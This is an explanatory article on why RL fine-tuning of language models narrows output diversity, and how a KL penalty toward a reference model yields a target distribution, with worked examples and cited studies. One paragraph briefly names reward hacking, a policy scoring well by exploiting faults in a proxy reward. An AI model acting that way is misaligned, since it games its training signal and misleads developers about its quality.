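# Diversity collapse when maximising a proxy, and KL-regularised distribution matching as a remedy

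## What does it mean for an optimiser to lose diversity?

Diversity collapse is the narrowing of a generative system's output after training on a single score. For example, a language model that could once finish a story in many ways ends up repeating a few of them, and a program that searches for drug molecules returns small variations on one structure. The outputs may still differ in wording but have the same meaning. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the system's probability distribution over outputs has moved from a fixed starting distribution. With this penalty, the best achievable result is a spread of outputs, called the target distribution, instead of a single highest-scoring output.

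### Policies and rewards

A generative model is a probability distribution over outputs. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Generating text means sampling from this distribution one token at a time.

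In reinforcement learning, the distribution being trained is called the policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a generative model should capture a varied set of samples, whereas a policy should pick the best action. A language model trained by reinforcement learning is expected to do both.

The reward is the number that training pushes up. Nobody can write down a formula for what people want from a reply, so developers train on a stand-in. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes the true reward $R^*$, which the developer cannot access, from the proxy reward $R$, which the optimiser receives. Two kinds of proxy are now most common.

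The older kind comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. People then compare replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer. Finally, the model being trained, called the policy, generates replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards replies with higher scores. A frozen copy of the model, usually from just before this last step, serves as the reference model, the fixed distribution that the policy should stay near. The reward model is a rough proxy at best. In two early studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, people comparing replies agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time.

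Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker, a function that tests, for example, whether a maths answer matches or an instruction was obeyed. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented family of language models, which otherwise kept the RLHF objective. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) defines the checker as a function that returns 1 for a correct reply and 0 for an incorrect one. A checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, but it is still a proxy, since a checker that tests only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses. RLHF normally includes the KL penalty, but some recent RLVR work omits it.

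### Four outputs, and two ways to compare distributions

In both methods, the whole reply usually gets one score, so a single prompt with a few possible replies, say four, is a reasonable small example of the problem.

| Output | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.05 | 1.0 |

The reference model's most likely output, A, is worthless. D is the best output but the rarest. B and C score nearly as well as D, and together they are nine times as likely. A sample from the reference model scores 0.425 on average.

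Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. The reference has an entropy of 0.50 × 0.693 + 0.30 × 1.204 + 0.15 × 1.897 + 0.05 × 2.996, or 1.14 nats. That figure means little by itself. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) explains that ecologists take the exponential of the entropy to get an effective number of species. A population spread evenly over n species scores exactly n, and an uneven one scores less. The reference has exp(1.14), or about 3.1, effective outputs out of a possible 4.

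A policy with probability 0.97 on D and 0.01 on each of the other outputs has an entropy of 0.17 nats, or 1.2 effective outputs. This is diversity collapse, but the average reward is 0.99, so the reward alone doesn't reveal it. Entropy can also fall without the loss of any good outputs. If we delete A from the reference and rescale the rest, the probabilities of B, C and D become 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The effective number drops to 2.5, but only the worthless output is gone. Training is meant to cause some narrowing of this kind, and any measurement of collapse has to separate it from narrowing that discards good answers.

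Entropy describes one distribution. To compare two, the standard tool is the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

the average, over samples from q, of the log-ratio of the two probabilities. By a result called Gibbs' inequality, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training directly from human comparisons, uses in its derivation, the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping q and p changes the answer.

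When a policy is trying to match some target, KL(policy‖target) is the reverse KL and KL(target‖policy) is the forward KL. The reverse KL penalises a policy much less for dropping outputs. Suppose the target is the reference itself, and the policy nearly abandons C and D, giving A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.624, 0.374, 0.001 and 0.001. The reverse KL is then 0.21 nats and the forward KL is 0.77. The reverse KL weights each output by the policy's own probability, so C and D hardly affect the sum. The forward KL weights each output by its reference probability, which is 0.15 for C, and that term alone contributes 0.75. If the policy drops C and D altogether, the reverse KL rises only to 0.22, while the forward KL becomes infinite.

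### Who needs the variety

Many tasks have little use for diversity. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) left summarisation and translation out of its tests because diversity is not necessarily desirable there. Korbak and colleagues partly disagree, arguing that even when a user wants one translation, a model that keeps a full distribution can provide a measure of its uncertainty. They add that choosing among many candidates often gives a better result than taking the most probable one.

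Diversity is most clearly needed when sampling repeatedly on hard problems. If only D solved the problem above, one sample from the reference would succeed 5% of the time, and twenty samples would include at least one success 64% of the time. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, saw this effect with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, which solved 28.8% of their test problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Those scores are old, but people still sample many attempts wherever a machine can check them. Kruszewski and colleagues work on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which software verifies each proof. The harder theorems there may be provable only by derivations that the model rarely samples, so making 256 attempts helps only if the attempts differ.

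In other cases, variety is itself the goal. A writer who asks for ten openings wants ten different ones. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites earlier work in which people who wrote with a language model's help produced less varied content. On contested questions, a narrow policy gives everyone the same stance. In molecule search, chemists want candidates that differ in structure, because near-copies can all fail in the laboratory for a reason that the score didn't measure.

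### Measuring diversity in text

Nobody can list every reply a language model might give, and two different strings may mean the same thing. Researchers therefore sample several replies to one prompt and compare them with each other.

The measure that takes the least compute is distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in the set divided by the total number of n-word sequences. For example, "The cat sat" and "the cat ran" contain four two-word sequences, three of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.75. Longer texts contain more repeated sequences, which lowers the score, so some versions correct for length.

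A second family of measures uses sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to sentences so that similar meanings lie close together. The diversity score is the average distance between all pairs of samples. Chemists do the equivalent with molecular fingerprints. One weakness, which Friedman and Dieng show, is that the average levels off as the number of distinct groups grows. A set that splits evenly into m completely dissimilar groups has an average dissimilarity of 1 − 1/m, so going from two groups to four raises the score from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from four to eight raises it only to 0.875.

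Their own measure, the Vendi score, carries the effective number over to samples. It takes a table of pairwise similarities, with 1 for each sample against itself, and divides it by the number of samples. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix are never negative and add up to 1, so they can stand in for probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy. Two unrelated replies score 2 and two identical ones score 1. Two replies with a similarity of 0.9 give eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05 and a score of 1.2. The same logic applies to the four outputs. If B and C were merely two wordings of one answer, the reference would have 2.4 effective answers instead of 3.1. (From here on, the four count as different in meaning.)

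These measures can give different results for the same texts, because wording can vary while meaning stays the same. Tevet and Berant asked crowdworkers for sets of replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set ranges from "Pretty much everything" to "Nothing, really". Another also uses varied words, but its replies, such as "Not much" and "It was pretty dull", all mean the same thing. Across 200 such sets, distinct-n failed to separate those with varied meanings from those with a single meaning, while human raters separated them clearly.

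Two measures of diversity can even rank the same sets of sentences in opposite order. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compares two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park, one of which consists of near-identical paraphrases. A measure based on overlapping word sequences gives the paraphrases the higher diversity score, 0.593 against 0.486. The Vendi score on sentence embeddings gives them the lower one, 1.9 effective sentences against 2.7. Karouzos and colleagues found that in the Olmo 3 family, wording grew more varied on open-ended tasks while meaning grew less varied, so a study that measured only wording would have missed the collapse.

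Embedding measures also have faults. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) splits diversity into variety (how many categories a set contains), balance (how evenly it covers them) and disparity (how far apart the categories lie). Entropy over the four outputs depends on variety and balance but not on disparity. Su and colleagues built collections of 10,000 items that varied only one of these components across five levels, then tested whether 21 measures ranked the levels correctly. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives, including the Vendi score. On real Wikipedia sentences, its correlation with the true order was about half that on simulated data, though it did better on some components with another embedding model. Much of the evidence about language models rests on average pairwise distance, so a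 reported percentage loss of diversity is best read as showing the direction of the change and its rough size.

### What pass@k counts

For tasks with a checker, most papers report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, this equals $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice p is unknown. Chen and colleagues draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute

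$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible k-sample subsets that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct out of 10 and k = 3, it is 56/120, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 ≈ 0.53. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 directly into the first formula gives 0.49, and this method underestimates pass@3 on average.

Researchers commonly use pass@1 to measure reliability and pass@k at large k to measure coverage, and one can rise while the other falls. Suppose a model solves each of two problems with probability 0.5, and training changes the probabilities to 1.0 and 0.1. Average pass@1 rises from 0.50 to 0.55, while average pass@4 falls from 0.94 to 0.67. For this reason, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports the whole curve from k = 1 to k = 256.

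Pass@k can thus detect collapse in which the model succeeds on fewer problems. It cannot detect narrowing among the correct answers to a single problem, because p is the only property of the model in the formula. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) looked for this undetected narrowing in practice in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*. They trained a small language model on school arithmetic either with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, here without a KL penalty, or by fine-tuning it on its own shortest correct solutions. In all three repetitions of each method, token-level entropy and the number of different answers per problem fell under GRPO and rose under fine-tuning.

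Part of that contrast reflects GRPO's higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer errors gives fewer different wrong answers. But among correct solutions alone, distinct-3 was still 15% lower for GRPO. Pass@32 was nearly the same for both methods, at 0.969 for GRPO and 0.972 for fine-tuning. A ceiling near 1 does not fully explain this similarity, because the gap between the methods was also no longer statistically clear from k = 4 onwards on harder problems, where pass@16 stayed below 0.67. The experiment used one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 100 test problems per benchmark, and on the arithmetic set it could have missed a real difference of two or three percentage points at k = 8 or 32.

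## Why does maximising a score concentrate probability on few outputs?

The average reward of a policy π is a weighted sum of the rewards of its outputs:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x).$$

Since r(x) is a fixed number for each output, J is linear in the probabilities. In the four-output example, moving one percentage point of probability from B to D adds 0.01 × (1.0 − 0.8) = 0.002 to the average, whether D starts with 5% of the probability or 95%. Because the gain stays the same, J keeps increasing until B has no probability left.

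### The best policy repeats one output

Let r* be the highest reward. Because the probabilities add up to 1, a policy falls short of r* by

$$r^*-J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,\bigl(r^*-r(x)\bigr).$$

No term on the right can be negative, so the shortfall is zero only if every output with a reward below r* has probability zero. When a single output has the highest reward, the only policy that meets this condition produces that output every time. Korbak and colleagues regard this as the basic flaw of reward maximisation for language models, because the objective penalises any probability on a second-best text, however good that text is.

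The optimum doesn't depend on how far ahead D is. If B and C scored 0.999, it would still put all the probability on D. Squaring the rewards wouldn't change this, because D would still have the highest reward.

When several outputs tie for the highest score, the objective favours neither a policy that spreads its probability among them nor one that concentrates it on a single output. Suppose a checker gives 0 to A and 1 to B, C and D. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that every policy that puts all its probability on correct outputs reaches the maximum of 1. A policy that always produces B therefore scores the same as one that splits its probability evenly among B, C and D.

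Reward models return numbers with many decimal places, so exact ties hardly ever occur in RLHF, and the optimum without a penalty is a single output. In RLVR, any problem with several correct solutions produces a tie. The argument above therefore can't explain why a policy trained with a checker would narrow among its correct answers. The explanation has to be how training changes the probabilities.

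### How the likelier of two equal outputs pulls ahead

Language models compute probabilities with the softmax function. Each option i has a number $z_i$, called a logit, and

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

A real model does this for one token at a time. Giving each whole output its own logit is a simplification, but it makes the dynamics easy to follow. Policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, move the logits in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out what an exact version of this update does. A small increase in $z_i$ raises $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers every other $p_k$ at the rate $p_k p_i$. With $\bar r$ for the average reward, the gradient is

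$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=p_i r_i-p_i\sum_k p_k r_k=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

The bracket, called the advantage, measures how much better than average the output is. The factor $p_i$ in front of it causes the trouble, because it gives common outputs a larger update than rare ones. The logarithm of the ratio $p_i/p_j$ is simply $z_i-z_j$, so for two outputs with the same reward r,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=(p_i-p_j)\,(r-\bar r).$$

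If both outputs are better than average, the likelier one pulls ahead, and the wider gap in turn strengthens the push.

The checker version of the example shows this in three steps. Each step adds $2p_i(r_i-\bar r)$ to the logit of output i. At the start the average reward is 0.5, so B's logit rises by 2 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.30, C's rises by 0.15, D's rises by 0.05 and A's falls by 0.50. Recomputing the softmax gives the second row of the table, and two more steps give the remaining rows.

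| Step | A (wrong) | B | C | D | Average reward | B ÷ D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.324 | 0.433 | 0.186 | 0.056 | 0.68 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 0.199 | 0.546 | 0.200 | 0.055 | 0.80 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 0.132 | 0.619 | 0.198 | 0.052 | 0.87 | 12.0 |

D is exactly as correct as B. Its probability rises a little at first, while A's is falling, and then starts to fall. B's lead over D doubles in three steps, while the average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.87.

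Sinha and colleagues' equation does not show that collapse is inevitable, as they claim. Two outputs with exactly equal probabilities stay equally likely under exact updates, and the drift fades as the average reward approaches r. If training on this example continued in very small steps, B would hold about 90% of the probability on correct answers by the time accuracy reached 99.3%. The effective number of correct answers would then be 1.4, down from 2.5 at the start. B's share would keep rising after that, but very slowly.

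The factor $p_i$ can also make the logit of a common output rise faster than that of a better but rarer one. With the original rewards, B's logit first rises at a rate of 0.30 × 0.375 = 0.113 and D's at only 0.05 × 0.575 = 0.029, although D scores higher. Exact updates would eventually reverse this, because B's advantage turns negative once the average reward passes 0.8. Training on samples might not reverse it if D has become too rare to be sampled.

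An outcome can start with a higher probability because more paths lead to it. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO found both endpoints early in training, but by the end it reached the one with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time, even with an entropy bonus. The same may happen in a language model when one answer has many more phrasings than another. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the outcome's frequency to cancel the factor $p_i$.

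### What sampling noise adds

In practice, training cannot compute the exact gradient, so it updates the policy using only a few sampled replies to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight replies from the reference model, D appears with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. In the other two-thirds of groups, D receives no direct update, and any correct replies sampled alongside a wrong one become more likely relative to D. Lochab and colleagues add that once an output's probability falls far below one over the group size, training almost never samples it, so it has little chance of recovering.

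Chance also determines which output dominates when several equally good ones start with equal probability. Lochab and colleagues compare the process to Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a coloured ball and returns it with another of the same colour, so early draws have a lasting effect on the mix. They ran GRPO without a KL penalty on a toy policy with 20 outputs, three of them correct. When the three correct outputs started with equal probability, the policy collapsed onto one of them in all five runs, choosing the same output in three runs and each of the others in one. When their starting probabilities were in the ratio 4:2:1, the policy collapsed onto the initially most likely one every time, and the entropy among correct outputs ended at 16% of its maximum, or about 1.2 effective outputs.

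Sampling noise can concentrate a policy on fewer outputs even when the average update is zero. Suppose a policy produces two correct outputs with probability 0.5 each, and every sample earns a reward of 1, with no average reward subtracted. With a step size of 1, the first sample raises the logit of the sampled output by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5, which changes the split to 73:27. The second sample is the same output with probability 0.73, and the split becomes 82:18. Otherwise it is the other output, and the split becomes 39:61. Weighted by their probabilities, these two changes in the logit gap cancel, but the expected KL divergence from an even split to the policy still grows, from 0 to 0.12 after one sample and 0.20 after two. If the policy reaches 100:0, every further update is zero, so it stays there.

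### A planning task where diversity kept falling

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect in a small, single-layer transformer that finds paths through a network of 100 nodes with randomly placed one-way links. Given a start and a target, the model wrote out a path node by node. It first learned from example paths, ten for each training pair of start and target. It then went through policy gradient training on the same pairs, with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise.

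Diversity here is the number of different correct paths in 100 samples for the same pair. Without a KL penalty, training accuracy reached 100% and stayed there, while diversity kept falling until the model produced only one path per pair. Accuracy on pairs outside the training set fell along with diversity.

Wang and colleagues explain this decline by proving that, once the policy takes only valid steps, its expected divergence from an even split over those steps never decreases from one update to the next. The proof generalises the two-output calculation above. On average the logits don't move, but the logarithm of the softmax denominator is a convex function of the logits, so random movements raise it on average. This lowers the average log-probability of the valid steps, which an even split maximises. A single update can still move the policy back towards an even split, because the result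 holds only on average.

Whether diversity keeps falling once accuracy is perfect depends on the algorithm. Wang and colleagues used the raw reward, so every correct path kept changing the logits. GRPO subtracts the group average, so a group in which every reply is correct gives no reward gradient, as Lochab and colleagues note. Under GRPO, the narrowing on a given prompt therefore has to happen while some replies are still wrong.

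Wang and colleagues also trained the model with a KL penalty that kept it near its starting point. The model retained many paths per pair, but its training accuracy stayed below 100%. Stronger penalties increased diversity and reduced accuracy. The penalty keeps a rare but valid step near its original probability, so the step doesn't disappear, but this also stops it from becoming common where the starting model gave it too little probability.

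In a second experiment, the reinforcement learning stage included pairs that the model had never seen. Strong penalties made it hard to learn the new pairs, while training without a penalty made the model forget some of the old ones. A penalty weight of 0.0001 gave the best balance, but that figure is specific to this tiny model and its 0-or-1 reward. The study also tested how well the model had learned which moves are legal in Blocksworld, a block-stacking benchmark, but this adds little evidence about diversity.

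### Perfect exploration and a perfect reward

Collapse can happen even when training finds all the good outputs, although poor exploration, which is often blamed for collapse, does make it worse. Korbak and colleagues imagine an optimiser that samples evenly from all possible texts, and its best policy still always produces the single highest-scoring text. The derivation for tied outputs likewise used the exact gradient, which takes every output into account, and in the grid experiment GRPO had already found the endpoint that it later stopped reaching.

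Reward hacking, in which a policy scores well by exploiting faults in the proxy, is also a separate failure. The optimum is D alone whether D's reward of 1.0 reflects exactly what people want or D is nonsense that the reward model scores too highly. A better reward can change which output scores highest, but as long as a single output does, the optimal policy puts all its probability on that output.

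### Is the variety worth keeping?

If D really is the best output, a request that needs only one answer gives no reason to want anything else, because the expected score is linear in the output probabilities and no random mixture can beat D on average. Translation and summarisation are the usual examples. Korbak and colleagues reply that choosing among many candidates often works better, and they have two methods in mind. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, a translation system samples many candidates and picks the one that is most similar, on average, to the others. Self-consistency has a model work through a reasoning problem several times and takes the most common final answer. Both methods need samples that differ, but the case for them weakens as training gets better at putting the best output first.

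Some readers raised a broader objection when Korbak presented the argument on an online forum for alignment research. They argued that the best action is not random, so training should often end with a policy that has no entropy, and that anyone who values diversity should put it in the objective. On this view, the KL term is an optimisation device that keeps the policy exploring and slows its change enough for the reward model to remain accurate on the policy's outputs. One reader saw no reason why staying close to web text would be a good way to get ten different samples.

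Suppose exactly one of two proof methods works, and each is equally likely to be the right one. A single attempt succeeds half the time whatever the policy does. The chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds is 50% if the policy always uses the same method, and 75% if it picks a method at random each time. So if the reward is given for the pair of attempts instead of for each attempt, the objective is no longer linear in the policy, and an even split becomes the optimum. If the model can also see its first attempt, it can always succeed without randomness by trying one method and then the other.

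Korbak replied that a perfect reward model may be unrealistic, and that human text already contains knowledge and values that the reward leaves out. If training only has to adjust the distribution of human text, the reward model only has to be accurate on text that resembles it. Korbak also argued that the disagreement depends on what the model is for. Closeness to human text may be only a means to an end for a model that makes decisions in the world, but it may be valuable in itself for a conversational source of human knowledge.

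The objectors are right that a reward for single outputs cannot encourage variety, but adding a term for variety to the objective is hard. The simplest option is an entropy bonus, which also rewards the policy for spreading probability over wrong outputs. In Lochab and colleagues' toy experiment, larger bonuses put more probability on wrong outputs. On four sets of maths problems, the best of four bonus sizes raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average pass@64 only from 81.85% to 82.04%. Their own method rewards evenness only among correct outputs. A KL penalty spreads probability according to the reference model, and a good reference model already gives little probability to nonsense. But the penalty can only preserve variety that the reference model has, and it also preserves that model's preferences among good outputs.

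## How does a KL penalty turn maximisation into matching a distribution?

The average reward is linear in the output probabilities, so nothing stops a policy from moving all its probability to the top-scoring output. The standard remedy subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. With π for the policy and π₀ for the reference, the new objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

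The positive penalty weight β sets how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the reference. For a language model, the formula applies to each prompt separately, and x ranges over all possible replies. Maximising J is the same as bringing the policy as close as possible to one particular distribution.

### Deriving the target

Writing out the KL divergence puts everything into a single sum:

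$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\left[r(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right].$$

Now take −β outside the sum and write r(x)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(x)/β), so that it can join the other logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}.$$

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't add up to 1. Let Z be their sum. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, the target:

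$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_x \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

The denominator is therefore Zπ*(x). Since log Z is the same for every output, it comes out of the sum:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\,\bigl[\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\bigr].$$

Z depends on the reference, the rewards and β, but not on the policy, so the only way to raise J is to reduce the divergence from the policy to the target. By Gibbs' inequality, that divergence reaches zero only when the two are equal, so the target is the only optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the equation holds for every policy, including those in a restricted set, such as the policies a given neural network can represent. If the target lies outside the set, the best policy in the set is the one with the smallest reverse KL to the target.

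With β = 0.5, the four-output example gives Z = 3.26 and the following target.

| Output | Reference | Reward | exp(r/β) | Reference × exp(r/β) | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.153 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 1.486 | 0.455 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.907 | 0.278 |
| D | 0.05 | 1.0 | 7.39 | 0.369 | 0.113 |

The average reward rises from 0.425 to 0.73. The effective number of outputs rises too, from 3.1 to 3.5, because A loses probability mostly to outputs that used to be rarer. D more than doubles its share but stays well behind B, which started out six times as likely.

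The optimum is no longer a single output because the penalised reward, the term in square brackets in the first step, falls as an output becomes more likely. Moving a percentage point from B to D always added 0.002 to the average without the penalty, but now each further point adds less, and eventually moving more lowers the average penalised reward. At the target, the penalised reward is the same for every output. For D it is 1.0 − 0.5 × log(0.113/0.05) = 0.59, and for A it is 0 − 0.5 × log(0.153/0.50) = 0.59, so no small shift of probability helps.

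### The penalty and the distance to the target

The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, while the KL divergence in the final equation measures how far the policy still is from the target. Here are both for four policies, again with β = 0.5.

| Policy | Average reward | KL to reference | KL to target | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.425 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
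| Always B | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Always D | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.18 | −0.50 |
| Target | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.59 |

Training normally starts at the reference, where the penalty is zero, and the policy has to move away from it to reach the target. A rising KL in a training log is therefore not a bad sign in itself. The policy that always produces D has the highest reward of the four and the lowest J, lower even than that of the untrained reference.

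Training logs can include an estimate of the KL to the reference, because the probabilities it needs can be computed from both models. The KL to the target also requires log Z, the log of a sum over every possible reply. When two policies are compared, log Z cancels, so the policy with the higher J is closer to the target. J alone isn't enough to calculate how far away either one is.

### Computing the penalty for a language model

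A language model's probability for a reply is a product over tokens, so the log-ratio between two models is a sum over tokens:

$$\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}=\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\pi_0(x_t\mid x_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of a short reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, while the reference gives them 0.25, 0.8 and 0.6. The log-ratios are 0.69, 0 and 0.41. They sum to 1.10, the logarithm of 3, because the policy is three times as likely as the reference to produce this reply. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.11, so a reward of 0.9 falls to 0.79. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the reward model's score is added at the end of the reply and each token receives its own share of the penalty.

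The log-ratio for a single reply is negative when the policy gives that reply a lower probability than the reference does, so the "penalty" on it is a bonus. The KL divergence is the expected value of the log-ratio over replies sampled from the policy, and it is never negative. Training has to estimate it from samples, and the estimates can be inaccurate.

The penalised reward contains π itself, so it changes with every update, while a standard policy gradient treats the reward as fixed. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak et al., 2022) shows that the standard gradient is still correct. The omitted term is −β times the average gradient of log π. That average is zero because it equals the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is always 1. Developers can therefore subtract the log-ratio from the reward and use an ordinary reinforcement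 learning algorithm.

### The entropy bonus as a special case

An entropy bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform reference. If π₀ gives each of N outputs a probability of 1/N, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\bigl(N\pi(x)\bigr)=\log N-H(\pi).$$

The objective becomes the average reward plus βH(π), minus a constant that doesn't affect the optimum. The target is then proportional to exp(r/β) alone. In the example, with β = 0.5, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.05, 0.26, 0.31 and 0.38.

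That result is attractive only because three of the four outputs are good. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible replies of 20 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Suppose 10³⁰ replies are sensible and score 1, while the rest score 0. The sensible replies get half the target's probability only if exp(1/β) is 10⁶⁴, so β must be about 0.007. This problem hardly arises when the reference is a good language model.

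For any reference, the penalty splits into two parts:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=H(\pi)+\sum_x \pi(x)\log\pi_0(x).$$

The entropy keeps the policy spread out. The other part rewards text that is likely under the reference, but it cannot prevent collapse by itself because, like the average reward, it is linear in the policy. If we drop the entropy from the example, each output's score is r + 0.5 × log π₀, which is −0.35 for A, 0.20 for B, −0.05 for C and −0.50 for D, so the best policy always produces B.

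In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) compared objectives with and without an entropy term for models that generate melodies and molecules. The version without it added only the pretrained model's log-probability to the reward. Its optimal policy was deterministic, so they had to add randomness back when generating. The KL versions included the entropy term, which makes the optimal policy itself random.

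### From control theory to language models

The mathematics comes from control theory, where researchers adopted it mainly to make hard problems easier to compute. A controller chooses actions to minimise total future cost, and finding the best action in each state normally takes a search. In *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, Kappen found a class of noisy continuous systems for which a logarithmic transformation makes the central equation linear, with the noise level acting as a temperature.

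Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* does something similar for systems with discrete states. The controller directly sets the probabilities of moving to each next state. Its objective includes a penalty equal to the KL divergence between those probabilities and the system's passive dynamics, which are how the system would move if left alone. The best probabilities then have a formula, so the controller doesn't have to search for them. They are the passive probabilities multiplied by an exponential of how good each next state is, then rescaled to add up to 1.

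*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates the effect with a coin toss. Heads has a loss of 1 and tails a loss of 0, and the controller can bias the coin but incurs a KL penalty for moving it away from fair. The expected loss plus the KL penalty is 0.50 if the coin stays fair and log 2 = 0.69 if it always lands tails. The total is lowest, at 0.38, when the probability of heads is 0.27.

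*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) applies the KL cost to whole trajectories, using the derivation above with costs in place of negative rewards. In one example, a planner has to move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring with four positions. Going left and going right are equally good, so a planner that only minimised cost could always go left. The optimal control under the KL cost gives the two directions equal probability for the first move.

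Jaques and colleagues brought KL control to pretrained sequence models and made diversity an explicit aim. They trained a network on melodies, froze one copy as the reference, and rewarded the other for following rules of music theory. They called this approach "conservative fine-tuning". They didn't rely fully on either the data or the rules, because networks trained only on data produced wandering tunes, and no set of rules captures everything that makes a melody good. Listeners rated the tuned model's melodies as significantly more pleasing than the original's, and the same method produced a higher share of valid structures when used to generate molecules.

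*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) added the penalty to a reward model learned from human comparisons. According to the paper, the penalty acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy where the reward model is still valid. In the writing style tasks, it was also part of the task, because people judged only the style and the reference model supplied the coherence and relevance they also wanted.

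They either fixed β or adjusted it to hold the KL to the reference at a chosen level. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, gives the rule for adjusting it. β increases when the measured KL is above the chosen level and decreases when it is below, changing by at most 2% per update. Since the target distribution depends on β, it also changes during training under this rule.

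Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2021) first wrote down the distribution they wanted and then trained a model to match it, using the forward KL instead of the reverse. Their method, distributional control, could handle requirements that apply to a whole collection of texts, such as that half of all generated texts mention women. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues argue that reward maximisation cannot express such a requirement, because a reward scores one text at a time.

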